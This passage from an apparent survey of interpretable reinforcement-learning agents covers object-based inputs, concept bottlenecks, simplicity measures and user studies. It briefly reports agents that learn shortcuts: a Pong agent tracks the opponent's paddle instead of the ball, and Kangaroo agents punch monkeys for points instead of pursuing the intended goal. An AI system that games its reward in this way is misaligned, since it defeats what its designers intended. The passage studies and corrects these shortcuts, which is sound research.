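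This suits engineers, who want to know which part needs work. But people who rely on an agent depend on all of its parts. If a driverless car has a readable rule for braking when it detects a pedestrian, but nobody knows what makes its vision system detect one, nobody can follow the decision from start to finish. Readers shouldn't take a claim that one part is interpretable to mean that the whole agent is.

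### From pixels to objects

A policy can't be easier to understand than its inputs. A typical Atari agent receives the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 greyscale pixels, which makes 28,224 brightness values. The meaning of one pixel's brightness depends on whether a ball, a paddle or the score is there. Kohler and colleagues (2024) therefore say that interpretable policies for Atari games need to work with objects instead of pixels.

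*OCAtari* (2023) presents a software library that gives the agent a list of such objects, each with a category, like ball or paddle, and properties, like position. The library can find the objects on the screen or, with less computation, read them from the console's memory. The memory is only 128 bytes, but the raw bytes are not a readable description of the game, so the library converts them into objects. The library can also leave out elements such as the score display.

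Switching to objects still leaves a choice about how to describe them. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) compares two descriptions. Most object-based agents receive absolute coordinates, measured from a corner of the screen. In the game Asterix, where the player collects items such as cauldrons, a cauldron five pixels to the player's right has different absolute coordinates at every location, so the agent has to learn the same response again for each one. The second description subtracts the player's position and velocity from those of every object, so a cauldron five pixels to the player's right has the same coordinates wherever the player is.

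Derstroff and colleagues trained transformers, a kind of neural network, on 13 Atari games, describing objects by either absolute or relative coordinates. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human reference score, the transformers scored 0.54 with absolute coordinates and 1.10 with relative ones. A network that received only pixels scored 0.69, so absolute coordinates were worse than no object descriptions at all. On modified versions of the games, the agents lost 30% of their score with absolute coordinates and 4% with relative ones.

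These agents make their decisions with neural networks, so the results concern performance, not how well people understand the agents. But the results do show a limit of decomposability. "The cauldron is at pixel 90" and "the cauldron is five pixels to the right" are equally easy to understand, but only the second corresponds to what the player should do. However, relative coordinates discard the player's own position, which the agent may need to infer from fixed objects, and someone has to choose which object to measure from. For table football, where the agent controls eleven figures, Derstroff and colleagues chose the ball.

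### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model forces decisions to go through quantities that people can name. A function g turns the raw input x into a list of concepts c, and a function f calculates the output from c alone. Since f never receives x, the output can't depend on anything the concepts leave out. A user can also correct a concept that g got wrong and see whether the output changes.

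Early concept bottlenecks mostly classified images, using concepts such as an object's colour. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to agents, which often need to know how objects relate to each other. Their Successive Concept Bottlenecks Agents (SCoBots) start from a list of objects and use fixed formulas to calculate relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects. A decision tree then uses these relations to pick the action. To get the tree, the researchers train a small neural network on the relations and then distil it.

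The relations matter more to the tree than to a network. When Delfosse and colleagues removed them and left only the properties of single objects, the tree-based agents did worse in six of nine games, while network-based agents did noticeably worse in only one. A network can compute whether the ball is above the paddle by subtracting one height from the other. An ordinary decision tree compares one input at a time with a fixed number, so it needs many comparisons to approximate the same test, but only one if the difference in height is already an input.

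The Pong version of a SCoBot shows how differently the parts of one agent can come out:

| Part | What it consists of | Is it transparent? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs: objects | Positions, sizes and other properties, which OCAtari reads from the console's memory | Each value has a clear meaning |
| Inputs: relations | Fixed formulas, such as the difference in height between two objects | Simulatable and decomposable |
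| Transition model | None | Does not apply |
| Preference model | The game's points, plus any rewards that a user adds | Simulatable |
| Decision-making | A decision tree | Decomposable, but simulatable only if the tree is small enough |
| Learning algorithm | Deep reinforcement learning followed by distillation | Not algorithmically transparent |

The entry for objects is generous, because a robot can't read object positions from a console's memory. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) describes SCoBots that instead find objects with detectors trained without labels. This makes the design more realistic but puts a neural network back at the start of the process. Delfosse and colleagues also simulated an imperfect detector that missed 5% of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels. Agents that used a network to choose actions learned about as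 well with these errors as without them in every game except Kangaroo.

### What the Pong agent relied on

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball, and a player scores when the opponent misses. A SCoBot averaged 17.2 points on a scale from −21 to 21, about the same as a pixel-based network (16.4). Delfosse and colleagues examined the SCoBot's decision tree and found that it based its moves on the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball.

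This works because the game's code makes the enemy follow the ball. Delfosse and colleagues found a 99.6% correlation between the heights of the enemy's paddle and the ball across 100,000 frames of Pong. The ball also flickers, so the enemy's paddle may be the more reliable signal.

To test this explanation, the researchers made the enemy invisible while letting it play as usual. Both the SCoBots and the pixel-based networks dropped to about the level of random play. Heatmaps of the networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so most people would have thought the networks were watching the ball. After the researchers removed the enemy from the SCoBot's list of objects and retrained the agent, it could play both versions of the game.

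This is good evidence that readable concepts can reveal a fault that neither the score nor a heatmap shows. People would also struggle to notice this fault by watching, since an agent that tracks the enemy moves much like one that tracks the ball. In Kangaroo, by contrast, anyone who watched a few episodes could have spotted that agents had learned to stay at the bottom and punch monkeys for points, when the player is supposed to climb up and rescue a baby kangaroo. Delfosse and colleagues corrected this by adding a reward for moving towards the baby.

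The evidence about the pixel-based networks is weaker than the evidence about the SCoBots, because nobody read the networks' policies. The networks failed when the enemy disappeared, but their training had also never included a screen without an enemy, and this alone might explain the failure.

### Later tests for shortcuts

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, used a version of Pong that avoids most of this problem. The enemy stays visible but stands still while the ball travels towards the agent, so the enemy's position no longer shows where the ball is. They tested agents trained on the normal game with six deep learning algorithms. The DQN agent's score fell from 19 to −15, and the PPO agent's fell from 18 to −15. Three of the others also ended between −13 and −18. But the IMPALA agent, which used a more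 complex network, only fell from 9 to 6, a difference small enough to be chance. Reliance on the enemy therefore seems to be common in Pong but not inevitable.

The Pong variant belongs to HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 altered Atari games. Most of the changes are meant to make a game easier or leave its difficulty the same, so a lower score suggests a shortcut rather than a harder task. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road. When one variant stopped all the cars, the DQN agent's score fell from 27 to 0. To check that the variants were easier, Blüml and colleagues had about 130 people play 15 of the games. People's scores rose in 13 of them, while the agents' scores fell sharply in most.

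Agents that used objects coped well with colour changes but still struggled with most changes to how a game worked. SCoBots lost the least performance, about 20% overall. Readable inputs therefore did not prevent shortcuts, and the original Pong SCoBot had learned one too, but they do make shortcuts easier to identify. A drop in score shows that an agent depended on something that changed, but finding out what may take many more variants. With a readable tree, the researchers could see which object to remove.

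### Whether people choose the right concepts

One objection to concept bottlenecks is that people may choose the wrong concepts. The SCoBots had concepts for distance and speed but none for the layout of a maze, which is a serious gap in Ms. Pac-Man. A network trained on pixels might also rely on patterns that nobody has a name for. A bottleneck agent for the same game couldn't use those patterns, so reading it would not reveal them. Some earlier bottleneck agents let unnamed information bypass the concepts. Delfosse and colleagues left out this bypass to keep the agent understandable, because with it a decision could depend on something the concepts don't show.

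Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, partly answer this by choosing concepts according to what the decision requires instead of by intuition. They count a concept as relevant if removing it would make the agent confuse states that call for different actions. In their example, four states form a loop, and the agent can move left, move right or stay, earning a reward in states 1 and 3. If its only concept is whether the state's number is even, it can stay in states 1 and 3 and move from the other two, and it earns 9.5 on average. If its only concept is whether the number is divisible by three, it can't distinguish state 1, where it should stay, from states 2 and 4, where it should move, and it earns 9.1.

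To apply this to larger problems, Raman and colleagues measure how far apart two states are by the largest difference between their Q-values for any action. The error ε of a set of concepts is the largest such distance between two states that the concepts fail to tell apart. They prove that an agent restricted to those concepts loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

of the best possible expected return. Their algorithm searches a bank of candidate concepts for a small set that keeps the error low. In their experiments, which included healthcare tasks, it recovered sets that people had chosen by hand and performed as well or better.

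The guarantee is loose in practice. With γ = 0.99, the formula gives 20,000ε. Discounted returns in MountainCar always lie between −100 and 0, so the guarantee is uninformative there unless ε is below 0.005. The experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

The method also answers only part of the objection, because it can't select a concept that is missing from the bank. To save computation, it treats two states as identical if no concept in the bank distinguishes them, so it would not detect that a concept was missing. It also would not reliably have prevented the mistake in Pong. In the normal game, the enemy's height separates almost the same states as the ball's height, so both would look relevant. Only a changed game, or a person who knows what Pong is about, could show which one the agent should use.

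A concept may also not mean what its name suggests. *GRAIL* (2026) describes an agent that learns spatial concepts such as "left of ladder" while learning to play. In Kangaroo it earned reasonable returns, but it sometimes applied "left of ladder" to a ladder on a different platform. Its concept "on ladder" favoured the top platform even for ladders lower down, probably because reaching the top brings a large reward. A reader who understood every word of this agent's rules would still misjudge what it was going to do. To count as decomposable, a model needs accurately labelled parts, and checking the labels means comparing each concept with the situations in which it is active.

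Researchers can also test whether an agent depends on a concept by interfering with that concept. In *Prism* (2026), an agent that plays the board game Go assigns each position to a concept, which then determines its move. The agent normally won every game against the program GnuGo. When the researchers replaced its moves under one concept, labelled C16, with random legal ones, it won 51.8% of games. Doing the same for most other concepts changed the win rate by less than 5 percentage points. Some of the drop must come from the random moves themselves, since C16 was active in 15.4% of positions and few players could waste that many turns without losing more games. The test shows that the agent's success depends on what it does under C16, but not what C16 would mean to a Go player.

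## Simplicity as a substitute measure

Tests with people are too slow and expensive for researchers who want to compare thousands of policies, so most measure simplicity instead. They count the leaves of a decision tree or the parameters of a neural network and treat a lower count as a sign of higher interpretability.

### Why researchers count

A computer can count the leaves of a tree in a fraction of a second and always gets the same answer, so two research groups can compare their trees without recruiting study participants. An algorithm can also optimise the count as part of its objective. For example, *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) shrinks a robot's decision tree from 33 nodes to 5 by accepting a loss of up to 0.001 in the robot's chance of reaching the goal.

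Small policies can still be hard to find. Finding the smallest tree for a given policy is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. Learning a small tree by trial and error is hard too. In *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026) made each comparison in the tree an extra action with its own reward, ζ. They describe the tree with the fewest nodes and the least depth as the most interpretable. In their grid of four squares, a tree with a single comparison reaches the goal from every square, and it is the best tree when ζ is between 0 and 1. If ζ is negative, the agent does best by making no comparisons and always moving the same way, and if ζ is above 1, by making comparisons forever and never moving. Even at ζ = 0.5, standard Q-learning found the one-comparison tree in only 3% of runs, whereas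 it found the best unrestricted policy for the grid in 50%.

The limits of human memory partly justify using simplicity as a substitute measure of interpretability. Psychologists' estimates of how many items a person can hold in mind at once range from about four to seven, so nobody can keep all 340 leaves of a decision tree in mind. Lipton also appeals to the limits of human cognition.

But this argument supports an upper limit on size more than a ranking by size. It doesn't imply that people understand a three-leaf tree better than a five-leaf one, or a 340-leaf tree better than a 3,400-leaf one, both of which are far too large to hold in mind. What counts as one item also depends on what the reader already knows.

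### Occam's razor is a different argument

People also prefer simple models because they expect such models to generalise better, whether or not anyone reads them. In machine learning, this is the usual reason for following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest of several explanations that fit the evidence equally well. An algorithm that can only choose among small decision trees has fewer opportunities to fit accidents in its training data, so its tree is more likely to work on new data.

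In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) note that researchers who evolve programs limit program size mostly to prevent overfitting, and that settings such as maximum tree depth are only loosely related to interpretability.

Rewriting a policy can make it harder to read without changing what it does. A programmer could lengthen the nine-number rule for MountainCar by adding hundreds of terms that cancel each other out. Both versions would choose the same action in every state, so they would generalise equally well and get stuck from the same starting positions, but only the short one would be easy to read. Its shortness is also no evidence that it works, since it fails from a tenth of the starting range.

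### The measures in use

Researchers have used at least eight measures of simplicity:

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The adjustable numbers in a policy | How the numbers combine |
| Nodes | The comparisons and leaves in a tree | How many of them one decision uses |
| Leaves | The end points of a tree, each with an action | How many comparisons lead to each one |
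| Depth | The comparisons on a tree's longest path | The size of the rest of the tree |
| Operations per decision | The calculations and comparisons behind one action | How large the whole policy is |
| Bytes | The storage that the policy takes up | Whether its contents mean anything to a reader |
| Description length | The bits in the shortest description of the policy in some language | Whatever the language already contains |
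| Verification time | How long a computer takes to prove or refute a statement about the policy | Whether a person could follow the proof |

Counting leaves gives the same ranking of binary trees as counting nodes, because a tree with L leaves has 2L − 1 nodes. Measuring depth can give a different ranking. A tree with 64 leaves has a depth of 6 if it is perfectly balanced, but 63 if every comparison except the last leads to one leaf and one further comparison.

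A plain count also treats all parts as equally hard to understand. Virgolin and colleagues instead estimated how much each feature of a mathematical formula matters, using 334 responses to an online survey. Their score, which combines how often people answered correctly with how confident they felt, is

79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5n₁ − 3.4n₂ − 4.5n₃

where ℓ is the length of the formula (its variables, constants and operations), n₁ is the number of operations, n₂ is the number of operations other than basic arithmetic, such as cosines, and n₃ is the number of times one of these sits directly inside another. Adding "+ x" to a formula costs 0.9 points. Taking the cosine of the whole formula costs 4.1 points, or 8.6 if its outermost operation is already something like a sine. Length therefore matters much less than the kind of operation. The score explains only about half of the variation in the answers,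 and it comes from formulas, so its weights may not suit trees or programs.

### A tree and a network compared

The choice of simplicity measure can reverse a ranking of policies. For example, a full decision tree of depth 6 for MountainCar has 127 nodes (63 comparisons and 64 leaves), but choosing an action takes only 6 comparisons.

A small network for the same task could have two inputs, two hidden layers of four units and three outputs. Its layers have 2 × 4 + 4 = 12, 4 × 4 + 4 = 20 and 4 × 3 + 3 = 15 parameters, for a total of 47. It needs 8 + 16 + 12 = 36 multiplications to choose an action.

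By size, the network is simpler, with 47 parameters against 127 nodes. By work per decision, the tree is simpler, with 6 comparisons against 36 multiplications. Nodes and parameters are different units, but counting every stored number doesn't rescue the tree. Each of its comparisons needs a variable and a threshold, and each leaf needs an action:

| Policy for MountainCar | Stored numbers | Steps to choose one action |
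|---|---|---|
| Nine-number rule | 9 | 6 multiplications, 6 additions, 2 comparisons |
| Full tree of depth 6 | 190 | 6 comparisons |
| 2-4-4-3 network | 47 | 36 multiplications, 36 additions, 8 checks for negative numbers, 2 comparisons |

Whether the ranking reverses depends on the depth of the tree. A full tree of depth 4 stores 46 numbers and makes 4 comparisons, so it is simpler than the network on both measures. Each extra level roughly doubles the stored numbers but adds only one comparison. Researchers will therefore nearly always favour trees if they measure work per decision, but will favour networks once the trees are moderately deep if they measure size.

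### Length depends on the language

Any count of parts also depends on what one part may contain. The nine-number rule switches between accelerating left and right along a sloping line, v = 0.044x + 0.013. An oblique tree can test which side of the line the car is on with one comparison. An ordinary tree can only approximate the line with a staircase. To stay within 0.005 of the line, it must divide the track into eight intervals and test the velocity separately in each, which takes 15 comparisons. Kinská and colleagues acknowledge that how well people understand a tree depends on the complexity of its comparisons as well as its size.

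A program's simplicity depends even more on the language it is written in. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proposed writing policies in a high-level language designed for the task, because such programs are easier to interpret and verify than neural networks. These programs are short partly because the language has built-in operations for steps that would otherwise have to be written out.

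One program in *Scheduling That Speaks*, for example, assigns jobs to machines in a factory using only two conditions and three possible outcomes. Each condition is a weighted sum of five concepts, such as the share of machines that are available. Each outcome is the name of an established scheduling rule, such as "SPT", which picks the job with the shortest processing time. Choosing an outcome takes at most ten multiplications. But the program doesn't define the concepts or the scheduling rules, because the language it is written in supplies them. The paper also separates choosing a rule from carrying it out when it estimates computing time. Choosing a rule takes time proportional to d × k, where d is the depth of the program and k is the number of concepts. Carrying out the rule takes additional time, which usually grows with the number of operations waiting.

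A planner who has used SPT for years doesn't need to read its definition, so the short program is a fair measure of what that planner has to learn, but someone new to scheduling would have to read the definitions too.

Computer scientists have a standard result that limits how much the language can matter. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x in a language A, written K_A(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program in A that produces x. For a policy, x could be the complete list of its states and actions. The invariance theorem concerns any two general-purpose programming languages A and B. It says that there is a constant c such that, for every x,

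K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

This is because an interpreter for B, written in A, followed by the shortest program for x in B, forms a program in A that produces x. The constant c is the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x.

The choice of language therefore matters little for very long objects. If the interpreter in each direction takes 10,000 bits, the description lengths of a ten-million-bit object in the two languages can differ by only about 0.1%. But the nine numbers of the MountainCar rule take up just 288 bits at 32 bits each, far less than the possible difference of 10,000 bits. Two policies are certain to have the same order of simplicity in both languages only if their description lengths differ by more than 20,000 bits, the combined length of the two interpreters. Few policies that a person could read in full differ by that much. A designer could even make the whole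 nine-number rule one symbol long by adding a command for it to the language.

The theorem also doesn't make the measure practical. No algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every object, and the length of any particular program that produces an object is only an upper bound on the object's complexity. The shortest program may also be harder for people to understand than a longer one.

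### Forty thousand policies in plain Python

In 2025, Kohler and colleagues tried to make different kinds of policies comparable by translating them all into one language. They chose to measure simulatability because it is the notion researchers agree on most.

They started with deep networks that performed well on tasks ranging from simple control problems to simulated robots and Atari games with object-based inputs. They distilled these networks into about 40,000 policies, made up of linear policies, ordinary trees, oblique trees and small networks of several sizes.

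Kohler and colleagues "unfolded" each policy into plain Python, with every multiplication, addition and comparison written out. Timing the original policies would have partly measured the speed of their software libraries. A network usually runs on a library that carries out a whole matrix multiplication in one fast step, while a tree may run on a different library with its own delays. The researchers then measured how long each unfolded program took to choose an action and how many bytes it occupied. The time and the bytes correspond to Lipton's two subtypes of simulatability.

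Trees ranked as more interpretable than networks when measured by time, but networks could rank as more interpretable when measured by size. The same reversal occurs in the worked example. Both reversals happen because a tree stores many branches but uses only one path at a time.

No type of policy offered the best trade-off between interpretability and performance on every task, and some simpler policies performed better than more complex ones. Designers therefore shouldn't assume that a readable policy will earn a lower return, or choose a type of policy before trying several on the task.

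Kohler and colleagues also asked which features of a task predict how interpretable its policies will be, and found that the number of variables in the state was the most important. In Seaquest, an Atari game whose state describes many objects at once, none of the small policies matched the expert. Some did in games with fewer objects, such as Pong.

The importance of state variables comes partly from how the measures are defined. A linear policy has one weight for each combination of input and action, so a policy with 100 inputs and 18 actions has 1,800 weights and does 1,800 multiplications per decision. Its time and size would rise with the number of inputs even if most of them were irrelevant. The Seaquest result also doesn't prove that the game has no readable solution, because Kohler and colleagues tried only certain types and sizes of policy and trained them by imitation. A program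 with loops, or a policy with better concepts as inputs, might succeed where these failed.

### Checking the proxies without readers

To validate their measures, Kohler and colleagues compared the results with earlier user studies, which had found that people understand small trees better than large ones, and trees better than models built from equations. Small trees also scored better than large ones when the programs were unfolded, and trees scored better than networks on timing.

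This is some evidence for the method, because a measure that rated large trees above small ones would have failed. But the test is weak, because the two measures rank trees and networks differently, so one of them was bound to match the user studies. Kohler and colleagues defend the measure that didn't match by citing Lipton's argument that a compact network can be easier to grasp than a deep tree, but this is not experimental evidence. The earlier studies were also largely about classifiers. Someone who wants to understand an agent may need to follow a sequence of decisions, and neither the earlier studies nor the new one included such a reader.

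There is also reason to doubt that a computer's effort matches a person's. In plain Python, a comparison takes about as long as a multiplication, but a person might need two seconds to compare two numbers and ten to multiply them. At that rate, the depth-6 tree takes 12 seconds per decision, and the multiplications in the small network take six minutes. The tree is then about 30 times as fast for a person, although the network's program has only about 14 times as many steps.

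A program with fewer bytes can be harder to understand. Renaming a variable from "s1" to "velocity" makes the program longer but easier to understand. Rounding −30.830 to −31 saves bytes, but it barely affects how well a reader understands the rule and might change what the car does.

Researchers have begun to replace these proxies with tests of whether a person or a language model can predict what a system will do. In the comprehension test in *ReShap*, which credits the protocol to Kohler and colleagues, people work out an agent's action from its policy. Other researchers ask language models to predict a model's outputs from an explanation, because human studies are hard to scale up. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these language models can bypass the explanation, so they may predict correctly without using it.

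### How hard it is to answer questions about a model

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proposes measuring interpretability by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about a model's decisions, rather than by the model's size. A type of model is more interpretable in this sense if the questions are easier to answer.

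They make this precise with complexity classes, which group problems by how the time needed to solve them grows with problem size. For a question Q, one type of model is strictly more "c-interpretable" than another if Q is in a complexity class K₁ for the first type and is hard for a class K₂ for the second, where K₁ is strictly contained in K₂. To keep the analysis manageable, they study models whose inputs and output are all yes or no.

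Take a car that brakes if

4 × pedestrian + 3 × red light + 2 × fast + 1 × wet road ≥ 5

where each input is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose all four are 1, so the total is 10 and the car brakes. One question is how few inputs would have to change to alter the decision. Removing the pedestrian leaves 6, so the car still brakes, but removing the red light as well leaves 3. The answer is two.

Another question is how few inputs are enough to guarantee the decision, whatever the others are. The pedestrian alone guarantees a total of only 4, but the pedestrian and the red light together guarantee 7, so the answer is again two. One can also check whether a given set of inputs is enough. Finally, one can fix some inputs and count the combinations of the others that lead to braking. If there is a pedestrian, seven of the eight combinations of the other three inputs do.

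Barceló and colleagues proved how hard each question is for three types of model:

| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that alters the decision? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the decision? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does a given set of inputs guarantee the decision? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
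| How many combinations of the unknown inputs give a yes? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial time" means that a computer can answer efficiently even for fairly large models. Almost all computer scientists believe that the problems in the other entries have no efficient general solution. Σ₂ᵖ contains problems that they believe are harder than those in NP, and #P contains problems that involve counting solutions.

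All four questions are easier to answer for trees than for networks, which supports the common view that trees are more interpretable. Three are also easier for linear models than for networks, and the fourth, exact counting, is equally hard for both. However, a computer can efficiently approximate the count for a linear model but, under standard assumptions, not for a network, an advantage the table doesn't show.

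The smallest set of inputs that guarantees a decision is harder to find in a tree than in a linear model. In a linear model, you can sort the inputs by how strongly they favour the decision and take them from the top until the rest can't overturn it. This works as well with 50 inputs as with four. In a tree, the comparisons on the path to a leaf always guarantee the decision, but some may be unnecessary. Suppose a tree first tests whether the road is wet and then, on both branches, makes the car brake if there is a pedestrian. Someone who reads the path would say that the car braked because the road was wet and there was a pedestrian, although the pedestrian alone was enough. In a large tree, finding the smallest set can mean searching through a huge number of combinations.

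Counting the input combinations that produce a given output is easier for a decision tree than for a linear model. Each path in a tree fixes a few inputs and leaves the rest free, so with ten binary inputs, a leaf reached after testing three of them covers 2⁷ = 128 combinations. Adding the counts for all leaves with that output gives the total. A linear model has no paths to add up, and checking every combination of 50 inputs would mean checking about a quadrillion cases.

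So whether trees or linear models are more interpretable by the formal measure depends on the question asked, much as it depended on whether one counts size or steps. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* later studied the same three types of model. It shows that in linear models, a set of inputs sufficient for all cases is harder to find than one sufficient for a single case, while in trees and networks it is easier.

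Barceló and colleagues also compared shallow networks with deep ones, using a finer set of complexity classes. They proved that, under an assumption about those classes and with limits on the precision of the weights, finding the smallest change is easier for networks with 6 layers than for those with 36. This fits the intuition that depth makes networks harder to understand, but it gives little guidance on choosing between, for example, two layers and three.

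This approach has the advantage that its questions resemble ones people ask. A patient may want to know what would have changed a decision, and an engineer may want to know which inputs were enough to cause it. The hard cases also apply to agents, because some policies have only two actions and yes-or-no inputs.

However, the results describe the worst case for whole types of model, and a particular model may be much easier to analyze. MountainCar has only two inputs, so there are only four sets of inputs to check, however large the tree is. Efficiency is also measured relative to the size of the model. A linear model can represent a majority vote of 21 people with 21 equal weights and a threshold of 11, while a decision tree for the same rule needs 705,432 leaves. A computer can answer the counting question in time proportional to the size of that tree, but this does not make the tree more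 interpretable than the linear model.

Barceló and colleagues say they don't offer a definitive notion of interpretability, because most definitions refer to people. They present their results as a comparison between a formal notion and common beliefs.

### Verification time

Kohler and colleagues turned the idea into a measurement by timing how long a computer took to verify statements about small networks. For MountainCar, a typical statement is that the policy never accelerates left when position and velocity are both positive. Verifying such a statement closely resembles checking whether a given set of inputs guarantees a decision, which Barceló and colleagues showed to be hard for networks in general. Networks that were larger or slower to run also took longer to verify, which Kohler and colleagues count as further support for their other two measures.

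For the nine-number rule, a person can check the statement with a little algebra and find that it is false. At x = 0.3 and v = 0.01, the scores are 0.557 for accelerating left and −0.093 for accelerating right, so the car accelerates left. This is a mistake, because the car would reach the flag from there if it accelerated right. Someone who only followed the rule's steps for a few ordinary states could easily miss it.

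Quick verification is useful in itself. A regulator who wants to be sure that a car always brakes for a detected pedestrian may be satisfied with a proof, even if nobody understands the rest of the policy. Quick verification is less convincing as a measure of understanding. A computer can check a statement about the grid-world agent's table of 40,000 numbers almost instantly by looking up every square the statement covers, but this doesn't make the table any easier to read.

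## Whether people understand simpler policies better

Counting leaves or bytes is only useful if people understand policies better when the count is lower. Researchers have seldom checked this for agents. In *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) write that nobody had systematically tested the readability of policies written as programs, and that authors commonly present a program and claim that it is interpretable. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points to the same lack of human experiments for decision-tree policies. Existing studies mostly ask people to read a policy and work out its next action.

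### A tree, a list and a network

*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2020) reports such a test with 15 people. The task was cart-pole, in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole balanced. Each person received three policies: a decision tree, a decision list (a tree in which one side of every comparison leads straight to an action) and a small neural network. They worked out which action each policy would take in five states, then rated statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow" on a seven-point scale.

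People rated the tree and the list significantly higher than the network and finished significantly faster with them. Silva and colleagues report no significant difference between the tree and the list. They don't report how many predictions were correct, so people might have made quick but wrong predictions with the tree.

The network was unusual because the researchers had reduced each of its weights to one of two values to make it easier for participants. It also had no activation functions, the simple operations between layers that let a network compute more than weighted sums. This made it mathematically a linear policy, like the nine-number rule for MountainCar. When participants saw the real network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it.

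The study suggests that people find a few comparisons easier to follow than a few weighted sums. This fits the guess that a person takes longer to multiply two numbers than to compare them. But all three policies were small, and the study doesn't show whether a large tree is easier to follow than a small network, which is the case where counting stored numbers and counting steps give opposite rankings.

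### Fifty people and one tree

The human study in *ReShap* had 50 participants and used the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. Participants saw a decision tree distilled from a trained network. In each of four questions, they received input values and had to work out which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded the answers, the time each one took, and how much the person trusted the tree on a scale from 1 to 5.

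The researchers present the results as charts and don't state the share of correct answers, the average time people took or the average trust rating. Because everyone traced the same tree, even perfect answers couldn't show that trees are easier to follow than linear policies, or small trees easier than large ones. They list the use of a single game and a single policy among their limitations. This design can't fully support their conclusion that the method preserves human comprehension and trust.

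It is also unclear which tree people read. The tree the paper prints for this game first tests Feature 13, but none of the four questions gives a value for that feature. They give values for Features 2, 4 and 12 instead, so nobody could have answered them from the printed tree.

The questions do fit a tree in an earlier paper by two of the same researchers. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, describe the same four-question test with 30 people trained in reinforcement learning. Their tree tests Feature 12, then Feature 4, then Feature 2, with thresholds in the thousands, like the values in the questions. The 50-person study therefore probably extends or repeats the 30-person one, and the two shouldn't count as independent evidence.

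The researchers built the two trees differently. Qian and Zhao fitted theirs to 36 states that they placed on the borders between actions. The newer method fits a tree to every state the network visited in 1,000 episodes. The paper's figures for return come from that larger tree, before the researchers pruned it to a depth of three to make it legible in print. The evidence that the policy plays well therefore comes from a different tree than the evidence that people can read it.

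### Predicting an action without learning about the game

Both trees take as input 16 numbers that a network extracts from the screen, none of which has a known meaning. One question gives Feature 2 as 6187.522, Feature 4 as 765.015 and Feature 12 as 6892.513. In Qian and Zhao's tree, a reader checks that Feature 12 is below 14173.283, Feature 4 is below 2304.729 and Feature 2 is below 6694.608, and arrives at action 7.

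Someone who has never seen Ms. Pac-Man can answer this question correctly. If the researchers had labelled the same three numbers as blood test results, the answer would still have been 7. The question tests whether people can compare numbers and follow branches, which is simulatability in Lipton's sense. Because nothing on the page mentions ghosts, it can't show whether people know that the agent is running from one.

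The ReShap researchers also asked a language model to explain one of the newer tree's decisions by translating the numbers into a reason specific to the game. According to the resulting text, the agent chose action 7 because Feature 13 exceeded its threshold while Features 7 and 11 fell below theirs. The text's only other claim is that the agent regards this as a high-certainty situation. The language model had no more information about the features than a human reader would, so it could only restate the path through the tree.

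In the paper's third task, LunarLander, a craft has to land gently between two flags, and the inputs are named physical quantities such as height and speed. One path in the tree checks whether the vertical velocity is below −0.05, whether the craft's rate of turn is below 0.02 and whether the vertical velocity is below −0.1, then fires the main engine. A reader can tell from this that the agent brakes when it is falling, and can judge whether that is sensible. The path in Ms. Pac-Man also has three comparisons, so depth doesn't capture the difference the names make. The human study left out LunarLander, so nobody knows how much the names would have helped.

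After an accident, an investigator could still trace an unnamed tree to confirm that the agent had followed its rule and that the software running it had worked correctly. But the investigator couldn't tell from the tree whether the rule was bad.

### How people explain an agent in their own words

Tracing also differs from how people explain an agent themselves. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes an experiment in which 30 people watched agents play the strategy game StarCraft II. A third received no explanation of the agents' actions, and the others received one of two kinds. The participants then predicted what an agent would do next and wrote down why, which produced 240 explanations.

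Most of these explanations referred to a future action that the current one makes possible. One participant, for example, thought the agent would train soldiers right away so that it could attack soon. A decision tree shows the current action and the conditions that led to it, so a reader has to infer the rest of the plan.

The researchers then designed explanations that combine a decision tree with a chain of causes and a likely later action. In a second study with 90 people, these explanations did better than two other kinds on measures including how well people predicted the agent's behaviour and how satisfied they were with the explanation. This supports telling people what the agent is likely to do later, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the tree.

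One answer in the first study also shows that predicting, understanding and trusting an agent are different things. The participant said the agent would attack because the point of the game is to destroy the enemy's base, and added that attacking was a mistake. If only correct predictions counted, this person would get the same score as someone who guessed the attack without any reason. On a trust rating, they might have scored lower than someone who liked the agent but understood nothing.

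### Which kinds of complexity slow readers down

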